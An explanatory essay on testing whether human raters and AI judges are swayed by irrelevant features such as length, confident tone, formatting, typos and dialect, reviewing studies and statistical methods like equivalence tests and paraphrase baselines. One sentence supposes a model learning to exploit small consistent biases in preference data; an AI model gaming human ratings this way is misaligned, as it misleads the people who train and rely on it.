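A tester who tries many features will eventually find a "bias" by chance. With 20 features that have no effect, and independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value below 0.0025. The tone effect in the worked example would still be significant, but many smaller effects would not. Listing the features in advance records how many tests to correct for. A tester who reports only the three most interesting of 20 results should still divide by 20.

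### Showing that there is no meaningful shift

A nonsignificant result may mean that there is no bias or that the study was too small to detect it. If 50 raters show an average shift of 0.05, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.19, the result is compatible both with no shift and with one more than half as large as the bias in the worked example.

To claim that there is no meaningful shift, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester chooses the smallest shift that would matter, say 0.10 points in either direction, then tests two hypotheses, that the true shift is 0.10 or more and that it is −0.10 or less. If the tester can reject both at the 0.05 level, they can conclude that any shift is smaller than 0.10 in either direction. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

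This requires much more data. With 50 raters, the 90% interval extends about 0.12 either side of the estimate, so the test would fail even if the observed shift were zero. With about 210 raters, it would have an 80% chance of passing if there were no bias. The threshold should depend on how people will use the ratings. A shift of 0.10 may be harmless in a survey but matter in preference data, where a model can learn to exploit a small, consistent advantage. The tester should set the threshold before seeing the results, since almost any null result can pass if the threshold is wide enough.

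With enough data, a shift can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. If the 90% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.06, the tester has good evidence both that a bias exists and that it is below the threshold.

### The MedQA comparison

People and AI judges also change their ratings when nothing relevant has changed. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, report that about 25% of survey respondents change their answer when asked the same question twice, even if they don't remember the first time. A tester who finds that 25% of labels flip after a change of tone may therefore have measured only this ordinary instability. Repeating some items unchanged would show how much instability there is.

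Rating unchanged items again is often too weak a comparison, because harmless rewording can change more ratings than repetition does. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave AI judges the same instructions five times and got matching verdicts 89.8% of the time. Agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It fell to about 0.40 on average when the researchers reworded the instructions in ways that human annotators considered equivalent. People working from the same rewordings reached 0.80. The researchers changed the instructions, not the items, but rewording an item could cause the same problem.

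In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence. The difference amounts to about seven patients and is well within what chance would produce. Without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9% could look like evidence of gender bias.

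These results don't justify saying that the model is especially sensitive to gender, but they don't rule out gender bias either, because a flip rate measures how often answers change, not in which direction. In the earlier tone example, 18% of labels flipped. Suppose a plain paraphrase of the same 1,000 claims flips 17%, with 88 changing to "accurate" and 82 to "inaccurate". The flip rates are nearly the same, but tone raises the share of claims labelled "accurate" by 10 percentage points and paraphrasing raises it by only 0.6. A tester looking for shared bias should compare those two shifts. The MedQA answers, such as diagnoses, have no natural order from low to high, so the flip rates can't show whether the gender swap moved them in a consistent direction.

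Yang and colleagues also re-examined the MedPerturb study, which had reported that patients' gender and the style of their messages influenced AI medical advice. They used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic, and two versions of the model Llama. For each edit, they wrote a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the text. Matching the share matters because heavier paraphrasing changes more of the model's answers. When the share of changed text rose from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers about whether patients could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%.

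After correction for multiple tests, only 5 of 120 comparisons showed a larger effect than paraphrasing. All five involved exclamations and other colourful language, and all were on the smaller model. When the edits were compared with repeated runs of the unchanged text instead, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing.

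The paraphrase standard can also be too strict. Rewording a medical description may change its emphasis, in which case some of the resulting flips are reasonable reactions to a new meaning. These flips raise the baseline that a real bias must exceed to be detected. With only 100 descriptions, the study could also easily miss a modest effect, and Yang and colleagues warn that their null results don't prove there is none.

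One study found a bias by measuring the direction in which scores moved. It asked the models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gender in each biography. In Qwen3-32B, the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more verdicts than paraphrasing did. But making the person female consistently lowered the model's internal score for "professor" relative to "nurse", by about 0.5 on a scale where scores typically varied by 15–20. The shift was very unlikely to be chance, but it was too small to change many verdicts. Graded scores can therefore reveal a bias that yes-or-no labels miss, and show whether it is large enough to matter in practice.

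### When typos create a bias

Measuring direction doesn't solve the baseline problem completely, because an edit with no relevant content can also push ratings one way. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, tested AI judges that look for social bias in text. One question described two named employees on a double shift, one of whom was exhausted by noon, and asked who lacked stamina. A judge read a response to the question and decided whether it pointed to one of the two people or was neutral. The researchers then added typos to about 30% of the words in 3,822 such responses and had four judges label them again:

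| Judge | Changed from neutral to naming a person | Changed from naming a person to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Ryu and colleagues compared the two columns with a binomial test, the exact form of McNemar's test. The imbalance was significant for every judge except GPT-5.4. They suggest that a judge has to process a whole response to recognize it as neutral, but can pick a person based on a surviving fragment. They did not check whether the judges picked the person a stereotype would suggest, so the typos may have made the verdicts hasty without making them prejudiced.

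The 3,822 responses came from only 42 questions, each repeated with 91 pairs of names, so a few unusual questions could have produced most of the flips. The researchers therefore counted flips separately for each question, this time with informal spelling and missing punctuation as well as typos. For Llama, changes away from neutral outnumbered the reverse in 41 questions and tied in the other. For Gemma, they outnumbered the reverse in 14 questions, were outnumbered in 6 and tied in 22, which is not a statistically significant difference.

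With three possible labels, typos that merely made judges less reliable would not increase flips equally in both directions, as Ryu and colleagues argue they would. About 55% of the original verdicts from the three smaller judges were neutral. If typos made a judge replace some verdicts at random, a neutral verdict could change to name either of two people, while a verdict naming someone could change to neutral in only one way. Changes away from neutral would then outnumber changes toward it by about 2.5 to 1. Gemma's 31 changes away from neutral and 9 toward it are compatible with such guessing, but the imbalances for Llama and Qwen are too large for guessing to explain.

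The same thing can happen with human raters and graded scores. If an edit makes an answer harder to read, careless raters may give scores closer to the middle of the scale, which lowers the scores of good answers and raises those of bad ones. In a set of mostly good answers, the average score would then fall, which looks like a bias against the feature. Comparing the shift for high-rated and low-rated items helps to detect this, as long as the tester sorts them by separate ratings not used to measure the shift.

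A placebo edit guards against such mistakes if it disturbs the text about as much as the target edit does. In Ryu and colleagues' study, adding particles from Singaporean, Indian and West African English to informally spelled text produced almost the same flip rates as adding internet fillers such as "lol". For Llama, the rates were 12.0% with the particles and 10.6% with the fillers. Someone who compared the text containing particles only with the clean original could have mistaken a general reaction to informal spelling for a reaction to those varieties of English.

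## Do length, formatting and confident tone sway human raters?

Many people suspect that human raters reward AI answers for being long, neatly formatted and confident. Researchers have tested length and tone by experiment, but most of the evidence on formatting comes from votes on unedited answers.

### Tone and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues ran an early experiment on tone. They had five language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, either normally or with an instruction to be uncertain, be authoritative, use simple words or use complex language. The raters did not see these instructions. The models produced 1,500 answers, and crowd workers made 7,200 annotations on them, including quality checks.

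One group of workers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. A second group marked which of seven kinds of error it contained, and had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. A third rated how assertive and how complex the answer was. Nobody could join more than one group, so no worker who had just called an answer assertive went on to judge its facts. For each kind of error, the authors also checked 300 answers themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each side found a factual error:

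| Style instruction | Crowd workers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found fewer errors as the tone became more confident, while the authors found more. Anyone relying on the workers alone would have concluded that the authoritative answers were the most accurate.

The gap between the two columns would widen somewhat even if tone had no effect, because answers with more errors give raters more to miss. In the answers written without a style instruction, the workers marked errors about a fifth as often as the authors did. At that rate, they would have marked errors in 2.6% of the uncertain answers and 5.2% of the authoritative ones. They actually marked errors in 7.1% and 2.2%, so they were much more alert to errors in uncertain answers and less alert in authoritative ones. The pattern was similar when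 answers misrepresented information in the request. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors the workers reported.

### Why the authors had to check

The style instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. With no style instruction, Command 52B answered a request for sloe gin instructions with a recipe in which the berries are pricked and put in a jar with the gin. In its authoritative answer, the berries are boiled with sugar and water. Its uncertain answer contained a disclaimer of knowing much about sloe gin, followed by instructions for making ordinary gin. These answers should not get the same label, so they are not matched pairs, and a difference in the workers' ratings could have reflected a real difference in accuracy. The authors' ratings give an estimate of what the workers should have found.

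The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers with no style instruction to 24% with the instruction to sound uncertain. Excluding them is reasonable because a refusal contains few facts to check, but it may have changed the mix of questions. If the models refused the hardest questions, the remaining uncertain answers would contain fewer errors for that reason alone. The uncertain answers also tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims.

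Comparing the workers' ratings with the authors' accounts for differences in the number of errors, but not in how hard they were to spot. A false claim may stand out more in a short, hesitant answer than in a long recipe. The authors' sample was also small. Their percentages correspond to about 6 errors in 48 uncertain answers and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, so the true error rates could be quite different. The authors also knew what they were testing, so they call their ratings a useful estimate but not a strictly unbiased one.

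Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between an answer's assertiveness and its overall score (1 would be a perfect correlation). This is weaker evidence that tone sways raters than it looks, because quality may itself make an answer sound assertive. A model that produces a full recipe, for example, has less to hedge about than one that doesn't. Raters may also find an answer assertive because they like it. Separate groups gave the two ratings, so one person's general impression couldn't produce both, but two people can form the same impression of the same text. This is more likely because the third group rated how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and an answer's quality is often what makes it persuasive.

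General impressions did affect specific ratings elsewhere in the study. Workers marked more factual errors in answers that belonged to a different request, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues leave open the direction of causation behind the 0.68 correlation.

### The same answer with a different explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, kept a model's answer fixed and varied its explanation, which avoided the need to check every fact. Participants read a question and the explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some questions were trivia, and others were multiple-choice exam questions on which non-experts do little better than guessing. In the experiment that varied the explanations, 179 people saw versions of three lengths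 that began with wording of low, medium or high confidence.

Confident wording raised people's estimates, and so did length. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The explanation did not affect whether the answer was correct, so the correct label was the same for every version. The model wrote each explanation afresh, so their content varied, and a longer one might have included an extra reason to believe the answer. But if those extra reasons had been very informative, they should have made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

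The experiment also shows why people might pay attention to tone. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigned to its answers, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Ratings that found no shift

For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues had a language model change how wordy or how emotional answers to questions from nine standard tests were. Computer science graduate students then compared each edited answer with the original on a five-point scale, where 3 meant the two were equally good. Three students rated each of 250 pairs for each kind of edit. Overall quality averaged 2.94 for wordiness and 2.97 for emotion. At first, these ratings look like evidence against the idea that such features sway human raters.

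Three students also rated answers that had a note or citation marker added but were otherwise unchanged. The additions concerned other reviewers' opinions, the evidence for the answer, the answer's author's social group, or how carefully someone had revised the answer. The average ratings were between 2.96 and 2.99. In all six cases, an equivalence test ruled out an average shift of more than 0.30 points.

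None of these edits changed how confident an answer sounded in the way Hosking and colleagues' instructions did, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other on tone. The second study also differs from the first in ways that make a null result more likely.

The most important difference is probably that Xu and colleagues' students saw both versions of an answer side by side. Raters who call two versions equal when comparing them may still react to the edited feature when they see only one. Hosking and colleagues' workers also saw two answers at a time, but these came from different models, so the workers had no second version with the same content to compare. Xu and colleagues used their ratings mainly to confirm that the edits had not damaged the answers, and a side-by-side comparison is well suited to that.

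The students' task was also easier. One question asked where a man was if he lay on soft moss and looked up at the trees, and every version of the answer chose "forest", so a rater could quickly see that the versions agreed. Hosking and colleagues' workers had to search whole guides and summaries for false claims. They earned 60p for each pair of answers, and the median pay across the study was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. Raters with a harder task and so little time have more reason to rely on tone.

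The edits were also small. The wordier version of the forest answer has 44 words instead of 28, mostly because of added phrases such as "Looking carefully at the passage, we can see that".

Xu and colleagues made favourable and unfavourable versions of every edit, but in their account of the human ratings they also don't specify whether the students saw one kind or both. One edit, for example, added a note that either 96% or 19% of previous reviewers had rated the answer highly. If the students saw equal numbers of each, and the favourable note raised ratings by 0.4 points while the unfavourable one lowered them by 0.4, the average would still be 3. For wordiness, where the two kinds were longer and shorter answers, the average rating varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.55, which is large enough to allow opposite shifts of about that size.

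An experiment on length suggests that expertise does little to protect raters from bias, so the students' expertise may not help explain the difference.

### Padding a review

The best evidence on length comes from Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and lengthened each by hand without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, turned section headings into opening sentences, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions and copied in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

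The researchers then randomly assigned 458 people who had served as reviewers or meta-reviewers (who oversee reviewers) at the conference to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. None had handled the paper whose review they rated. They knew the study was about review quality, but not that it was about length. On a seven-point scale, the originals averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29. If we pick one rating of each version of the same review at random, the padded version scores higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half.

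Evaluators also rated four aspects of each review on a five-point scale. The padded versions scored higher on all of them:

| Aspect | Average increase |
|---|---|
| Covers all the required aspects | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 |
| Supports its evaluations | 0.31 |
| Shows understanding of the paper | 0.25 |

Part of the increase for coverage may be deserved, because a copy of the abstract would fill a real gap if the original summary was thin. That doesn't explain as easily why evaluators thought a review supported its criticisms better after its summary was repeated. Since the padding nearly triples the reading time, the rating for overall quality probably should have stayed the same or fallen, so the 0.56-point rise may understate the bias.

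An equally large shift on Xu and colleagues' five-point scale would be about 0.37 points, which their equivalence test would have detected. Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators were at least as expert as the graduate students, so the amount of padding and seeing only one version are better explanations for the different results than expertise. Scores rose less among meta-reviewers, the most senior group (0.39), than among reviewers (0.58), but with only 124 meta-reviewers, that difference could easily be due to chance.

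The experiment's main weakness is that it used only ten reviews, and the effect might be noticeably larger or smaller for another ten. The ratings also had no consequences for anyone, and people might read more carefully when their ratings do.

### Longer answers with different content

Other experiments on length are closer to how people use AI, but they change what the text contains. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents to three standards of quality, and practising lawyers compared them. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so it was almost impossible to separate a preference for quality from a preference for length.

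To separate length from quality, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker document, which had been the shorter one, to make it longer than the better document by about the same number of words. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, this time with the rewritten version. The share of judgements that favoured the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang, Chen and colleagues estimate the contribution of length with a simple model. Let *Q* be the advantage that comes from quality and *L* the advantage that comes from being longer. Then

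$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

Solving the two equations gives *L* = 13.3 percentage points and *Q* = 7.0. By this calculation, about two thirds of the better document's original advantage was associated with its length.

The model assumes that the new documents differed from the old ones only in length. But a language model that has to fill more pages may add useful analysis, and the researchers accept they can't separate this from bias. The lawyers also didn't simply prefer more words. In the original comparisons, they chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest.

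Wu and Aji had tried something similar three years earlier in *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length (about 50 or 100 words) and the number and kind of mistakes. They then edited by hand the answers that did not follow the instructions. Two groups, 377 crowd workers and 20 people with at least a master's degree, compared the answers in pairs. The paper reports the results as Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one contestant beats another.

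The crowd workers' ratings imply that a long answer with several major factual errors would beat a short, correct one 58% of the time. The graduates' ratings imply 31%, although the graduates judged only 200 pairs across all 12 kinds of answer. Both groups preferred long correct answers to short correct ones by about two to one.

That last preference may be legitimate, because the longer answers contained more information and the judges had been asked to consider level of detail, among other things. The first result may reflect the crowd workers' inattention more than a preference for length. The workers' ratings imply that answers with major errors would win about 41% of the time against correct answers of the same length. One of the answers with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Wu and Aji's experiment is good evidence that many crowd workers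 don't check facts, but it can't show how much they would favour longer answers with the same content.

Adding an explanation to an AI answer can have a similar effect. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, right or wrong, and rate the responses more highly. However, an explanation adds new content that people may reasonably want.

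Small differences in length may not matter. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), tailoring an assistant's answers to the user made them 21 words longer, but length did not predict how much the answers persuaded people. This is only weak evidence of no effect, because the experiment tested other features and adjusted for length statistically.

### Votes on unedited answers

Much of what people say about formatting goes back to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by their votes. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group then running it, tried to remove the influence of style from the ranking. Its method was a regression on existing votes. If β is the strength of a model and Δ is the difference in some feature between the two answers, such as length, then

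$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,\Delta\big),$$

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient γ measures how strongly the feature goes with winning once the strengths of the two models are taken into account.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied the same approach to about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. They added measures of vocabulary and sentence structure. The table gives the change in the odds of winning that goes with one standard deviation more of each feature, when all the features are in the regression together:

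| Feature | Chatbot Arena | Compar:IA |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +28% | +8.3% |
| Bold text | +1.9% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +2.4% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +3.1% | +1.7% (not significant) |

A 28% rise in the odds raises an even chance of winning to 56%. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their combined total, while the French study used the raw difference. Length is still far ahead of every other feature in the first column, and bold text ranks first in the second.

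One reason for these unstable results is that long answers also tend to have more bold text, headings and lists, so the estimated effect of each feature depends on which others are in the regression. In the French data, bold text goes with 27% better odds when it is the only style feature in the regression, 19% when other formatting is included, and 11% when length and language are also included. In the Chatbot Arena data, the coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added.

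Even with more features, the regression still compares different answers rather than edited versions of the same answer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where showing the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The estimated effect of length would then include some votes that raters gave for the reasoning. Headings might similarly be more common in answers with well-organised content.

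A later analysis by Arena shows that win rates alone can be misleading about whether tone sways raters. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes the second result to some users asking a chatbot to insult them and then voting for the one that does it well. In those conversations, a negative tone is part of what the user asked for.

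If votes for style were pure bias, adjusting for style should make rankings agree better with independent tests of ability. The full adjustment by Zilinskas and colleagues moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured ability any better. This doesn't prove that the style effects are deserved, because the benchmarks test different things from what users ask about. Still, it means an adjusted ranking should not be treated as the original with the bias removed, and the researchers recommend publishing both.

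### How far to trust each result

The evidence is strongest for length. Goldberg and colleagues' experiment is close to an ideal invariance test, and its result is hard to explain without a shared bias. Experts who saw only one version gave higher ratings when it contained a large amount of useless text. The experiment does not show whether one extra sentence matters, or how strongly people would react to padding in a chatbot's answer, where they may care more about directness. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem, which suggests that crude padding would eventually lower scores.

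There is good evidence that a confident tone makes people more inclined to believe an answer. Steyvers and colleagues found this with the answer held fixed, and Hosking and colleagues found that people missed more errors in confident answers. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the first study rewrote the explanations and the second changed the answers themselves. An experiment that changed only a few words, such as "I think" and "definitely", would give a better estimate. The evidence is poor that emotional tone sways people when the content stays the same.

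The evidence that formatting sways raters is the weakest of the three, though formatting is the easiest to test. The votes show that formatted answers win more often, but not why. Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs included answers with and without lists, but people saw both versions together. A tester could instead use a program to strip the formatting from a set of answers, then show each version to a separate group. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

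## Does dialect change the rating of the same content?

In 1958 and 1959, the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues recorded four bilingual men in Montreal reading the same philosophical passage twice, once in French and once in English. They asked 130 young Montrealers, some English-speaking and some French-speaking, to judge each speaker's personality from his voice. The listeners did not know that they were hearing these four men twice. To prevent them from noticing, the researchers added recordings of two other men, alternated the languages, played each man's two recordings as far apart as possible, and told listeners to expect ten different speakers.

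In what linguists call the matched-guise technique, listeners rate recordings of the same man speaking English and French. This works as an invariance test because his intelligence doesn't change with the language. If listeners rate it differently in the two recordings, at least one rating is wrong.

Both groups of listeners preferred the English recordings, as Kircher (2014) recounts in *Thirty Years After Bill 101*. However, the French-speaking listeners rated the French recordings higher on a few traits, such as kindness and religiosity, according to Schiffman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania. Listeners' own attitudes towards English and French Canadians were only weakly related to their ratings, so the researchers concluded that the whole community shared a stereotype, including the French speakers it disadvantaged.

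English speakers held a disproportionate share of the well-paid jobs in 1950s Montreal, so language was also a clue to a stranger's position. A listener who relied on that clue might have guessed well about strangers in general but wrongly about these four men.

Later studies in Montreal show that such a bias can change as a society changes. Researchers usually sort the traits into status, such as intelligence, and solidarity, such as kindness, as Loureiro-Rodríguez and Acar (2022) explain in *The Matched-Guise Technique*. In 1984, seven years after a law strengthened the position of French in Quebec, French-speaking teenagers still rated English higher for status but rated the two languages equally for solidarity. But French speakers again favoured English on both in a 2004 experiment, which Laur (2016) describes in *Evaluational reactions to spoken French and English in Montreal*.

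In 2007, Kircher gave 147 young Montrealers a questionnaire and a matched-guise test. Their answers suggested that they knew they were expected to feel attached to French, but that they privately felt more positive about English. A tester using only the questionnaire could have missed that preference.

Using the same speaker for both versions doesn't remove every unintended difference between them. Deutschmann and Steinvall (2023), in *‘To my surprise, I don’t particularly like my own opinions’*, list the usual criticisms. A speaker may vary in speed, volume or pitch between recordings, and a passage read aloud is unlike ordinary speech. Rating scales may also prompt listeners to look for contrasts they wouldn't otherwise notice. With only four speakers, one man who read better in English could noticeably affect the result.

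### When listeners know the speaker is the same

Soukup, in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, questions whether listeners must be kept from knowing that they are rating the same speaker twice. While preparing a study in Oman, Soukup tested the recordings on one speaker's nephew. He lived with his aunt and recognised her voice, but still rated her as much less educated, and slightly more likeable, when she spoke the minority language Baluchi instead of Arabic.

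In 2012, Soukup tested this "open-guise" method on 123 Austrian students. Two women and a man each read a one-minute argument about genetically engineered food in standard Austrian German and in dialect. Soukup told the students in advance that they would hear each speaker twice. These are some of their average ratings on a five-point scale:

| Speaker | Educated (standard) | Educated (dialect) | Honest (standard) | Honest (dialect) |
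|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 4.09 | 3.27 | 3.70 | 4.12 |
| Second woman | 3.42 | 2.95 | 3.43 | 4.14 |
| Man | 3.78 | 2.90 | 3.78 | 4.25 |

Raters who see both versions of an item may make their ratings match, but these students did not. One likely reason is that Soukup asked how the speakers would come across to a public audience, and dialect is relevant to that question. If Austrian audiences do think that dialect speakers sound less educated, the students answered correctly, whatever they thought themselves. The question suited Soukup's purpose of finding out what Austrians associate with each way of speaking. A tester looking for bias would need to ask how educated the speaker actually is.

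The students always heard the standard version first, so the order may have contributed to the differences. The results also depended on the speaker. Ratings of intelligence fell by more than half a point when the first woman and the man switched to dialect, but hardly changed for the second woman (3.35 and 3.30). Soukup suspects that something about her delivery in the standard version, such as her pitch or tone of voice, put listeners off. A study with only one of these speakers could have found that dialect lowers ratings of intelligence or that it hardly affects them, depending on the speaker chosen.

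### Telling raters about the dialect

In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, an automated tool trained on crowd workers' ratings, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, which examines whether the people who label such training data misjudge the dialect.

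They first took two large collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers and used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely workers were to call it offensive in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the other (0.35). A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

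The tweets also differed in content, so these correlations don't show that workers reacted to dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber partly addressed this in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) by comparing tweets that contained the same keyword. Classifiers trained on several collections of labeled tweets still flagged African American English more often, though the gap was usually smaller.

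Sap and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they left the tweets unchanged and varied what workers knew about them. Three separate groups rated 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

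| Information shown | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Workers could also answer "maybe", which the researchers counted as half a "yes". With this scoring, both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly lowered ratings of whether it offended the workers themselves.

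Rewriting "I saw his ass yesterday" in standard English changes both the words and the apparent speaker, so a change in rating would not show which one raters responded to. Raters who find the rewrite less offensive may object to the original words from anyone, or they may have misunderstood what those words mean in the dialect. The rewrite may also change the correct label, since the offensiveness of some words depends on who uses them.

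In the experiment, each tweet had the same words and author in all three groups, so its correct label was also the same, even if that label depended on the author. The average rating for offence to anyone was 0.55 without the extra information and 0.44 with it, so the average errors of the two groups must add up to at least 0.11. This holds even if the program misidentified some dialects.

The comparison doesn't show which group's ratings were more accurate. Workers who knew the dialect may have corrected a misunderstanding, or they may have become too lenient and excused real insults in African American English. A sensitivity test using clearly abusive tweets in the dialect would help distinguish these two explanations.

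In the instructions, Sap and colleagues also told the two informed groups that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave the group that saw the author's race examples of harmless tweets by Black authors. Some workers may simply have followed this advice. A tester could separate the effect of the labels from that of the advice by giving one group only the dialect labels. Sap and colleagues also warn that workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

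The groups had only 110, 143 and 81 workers, who could each rate as many tweets as they liked. A few lenient workers who rated many tweets could therefore have shifted a group's average. This is less likely to explain the whole result, because ratings fell by similar amounts in two separate groups.

### Is dialect relevant to sounding professional?

Language models now do much of this labelling. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 15 matched pairs of short self-introductions and 20 matched pairs of messages expressing frustration or confrontation. Each pair had a standard English version and an African American English version, which Törnberg made from the standard one by adding features such as "ain't", "gon'" for "going to" and double negatives.

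The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text. Törnberg measured the gap as the share of "yes" answers for the dialect versions minus the share for the standard ones. For professional tone, the average gap was −0.774. With that gap, a model that called 90 of 100 standard texts professional would call only about 13 of the dialect versions professional. All 19 models had a negative gap, ranging from −0.145 to −0.988. For toxicity, the average gap was only +0.091, and 18 of the 19 models were more likely to call the dialect messages toxic.

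The larger gap is not necessarily better evidence of bias, because that depends on what "professional" means. If it means following the conventions most employers expect, dialect is relevant and many of the models' answers may be correct, but if it means clear, courteous and suited to the job, dialect shouldn't matter as long as the reader understands it. Törnberg argues that there is no linguistic basis for rating the dialect as less professional, since it has consistent grammatical rules like any other variety of English, but linguistics doesn't settle which meaning is right.

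Critics of the employers' convention can argue that it is a prejudice and that a model that applies it helps sustain it. That is a good reason not to use such ratings in hiring, but it doesn't show that the model has misjudged what employers expect. A tester could avoid the ambiguity by asking separately whether a message is polite, whether it is clear and whether it follows a particular company's style guide. Dialect should not affect the answer about politeness, but it may well affect the answer about the style guide.

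Toxicity is a better criterion for an invariance test, because saying "ain't" instead of "isn't" doesn't make a message more abusive. The smaller gap is therefore easier to interpret as a bias. But it rests on only 20 messages, and all 19 models rated the same ones. If the edits made a few of those messages sound harsher, that could have shifted most of the models' ratings in the same direction.

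Some of Törnberg's questions were about the writer. The gap was −0.688 for whether the writer was an educated speaker and −0.179 for whether the writer was intelligent. For these questions, dialect, like a name, might be evidence about the correct label without being part of it. A person who can write in both varieties has the same education whichever one they use, but a model with no other information about the writer might still treat dialect as a clue.

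That defence does not apply to every answer. Llama 4 Maverick answered "yes" to a question about imprisonment for 22% of the dialect introductions and none of the standard ones. The model was instructed to answer "yes" only if the statement was more likely true than not. Most speakers of African American English have never been to prison, so even a model that used dialect as statistical evidence should have answered "no".

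### Why names had smaller effects

Törnberg also tested the same models with names. Each of 211 short introductions appeared with different names, as in "Hi, I'm [name]. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The table compares the effects of dialect and of Black names, in percentage points:

| Question | Dialect instead of standard English | Black name instead of white name |
|---|---|---|
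| Professional tone | −77.4 | −0.9 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | −2.0 |
| Self-disciplined | −14.8 | −6.0 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | +3.1 |

Names had a much smaller effect, and for hiring the effect was in the opposite direction. All 19 models were slightly more likely to call people with Black names hireable, though the difference was not statistically significant for any single model. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid the best-known kind of hiring discrimination and have overcorrected. It is easy to check whether a model treats two names differently, but harder to notice a penalty for dialect. (The next section covers experiments with names on résumés and manuscripts.)

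A simpler explanation is that replacing a name leaves the style of the text alone, while changing the dialect alters grammar and spelling throughout. Models may be marking down informal writing regardless of the writer's race. Törnberg did not compare dialect with informal standard English, such as "gonna" and "workin'", which would have helped to test this. Some of the names may also have been weak signals of race, since the Black names included Harriet, Bryant and Chadwick.

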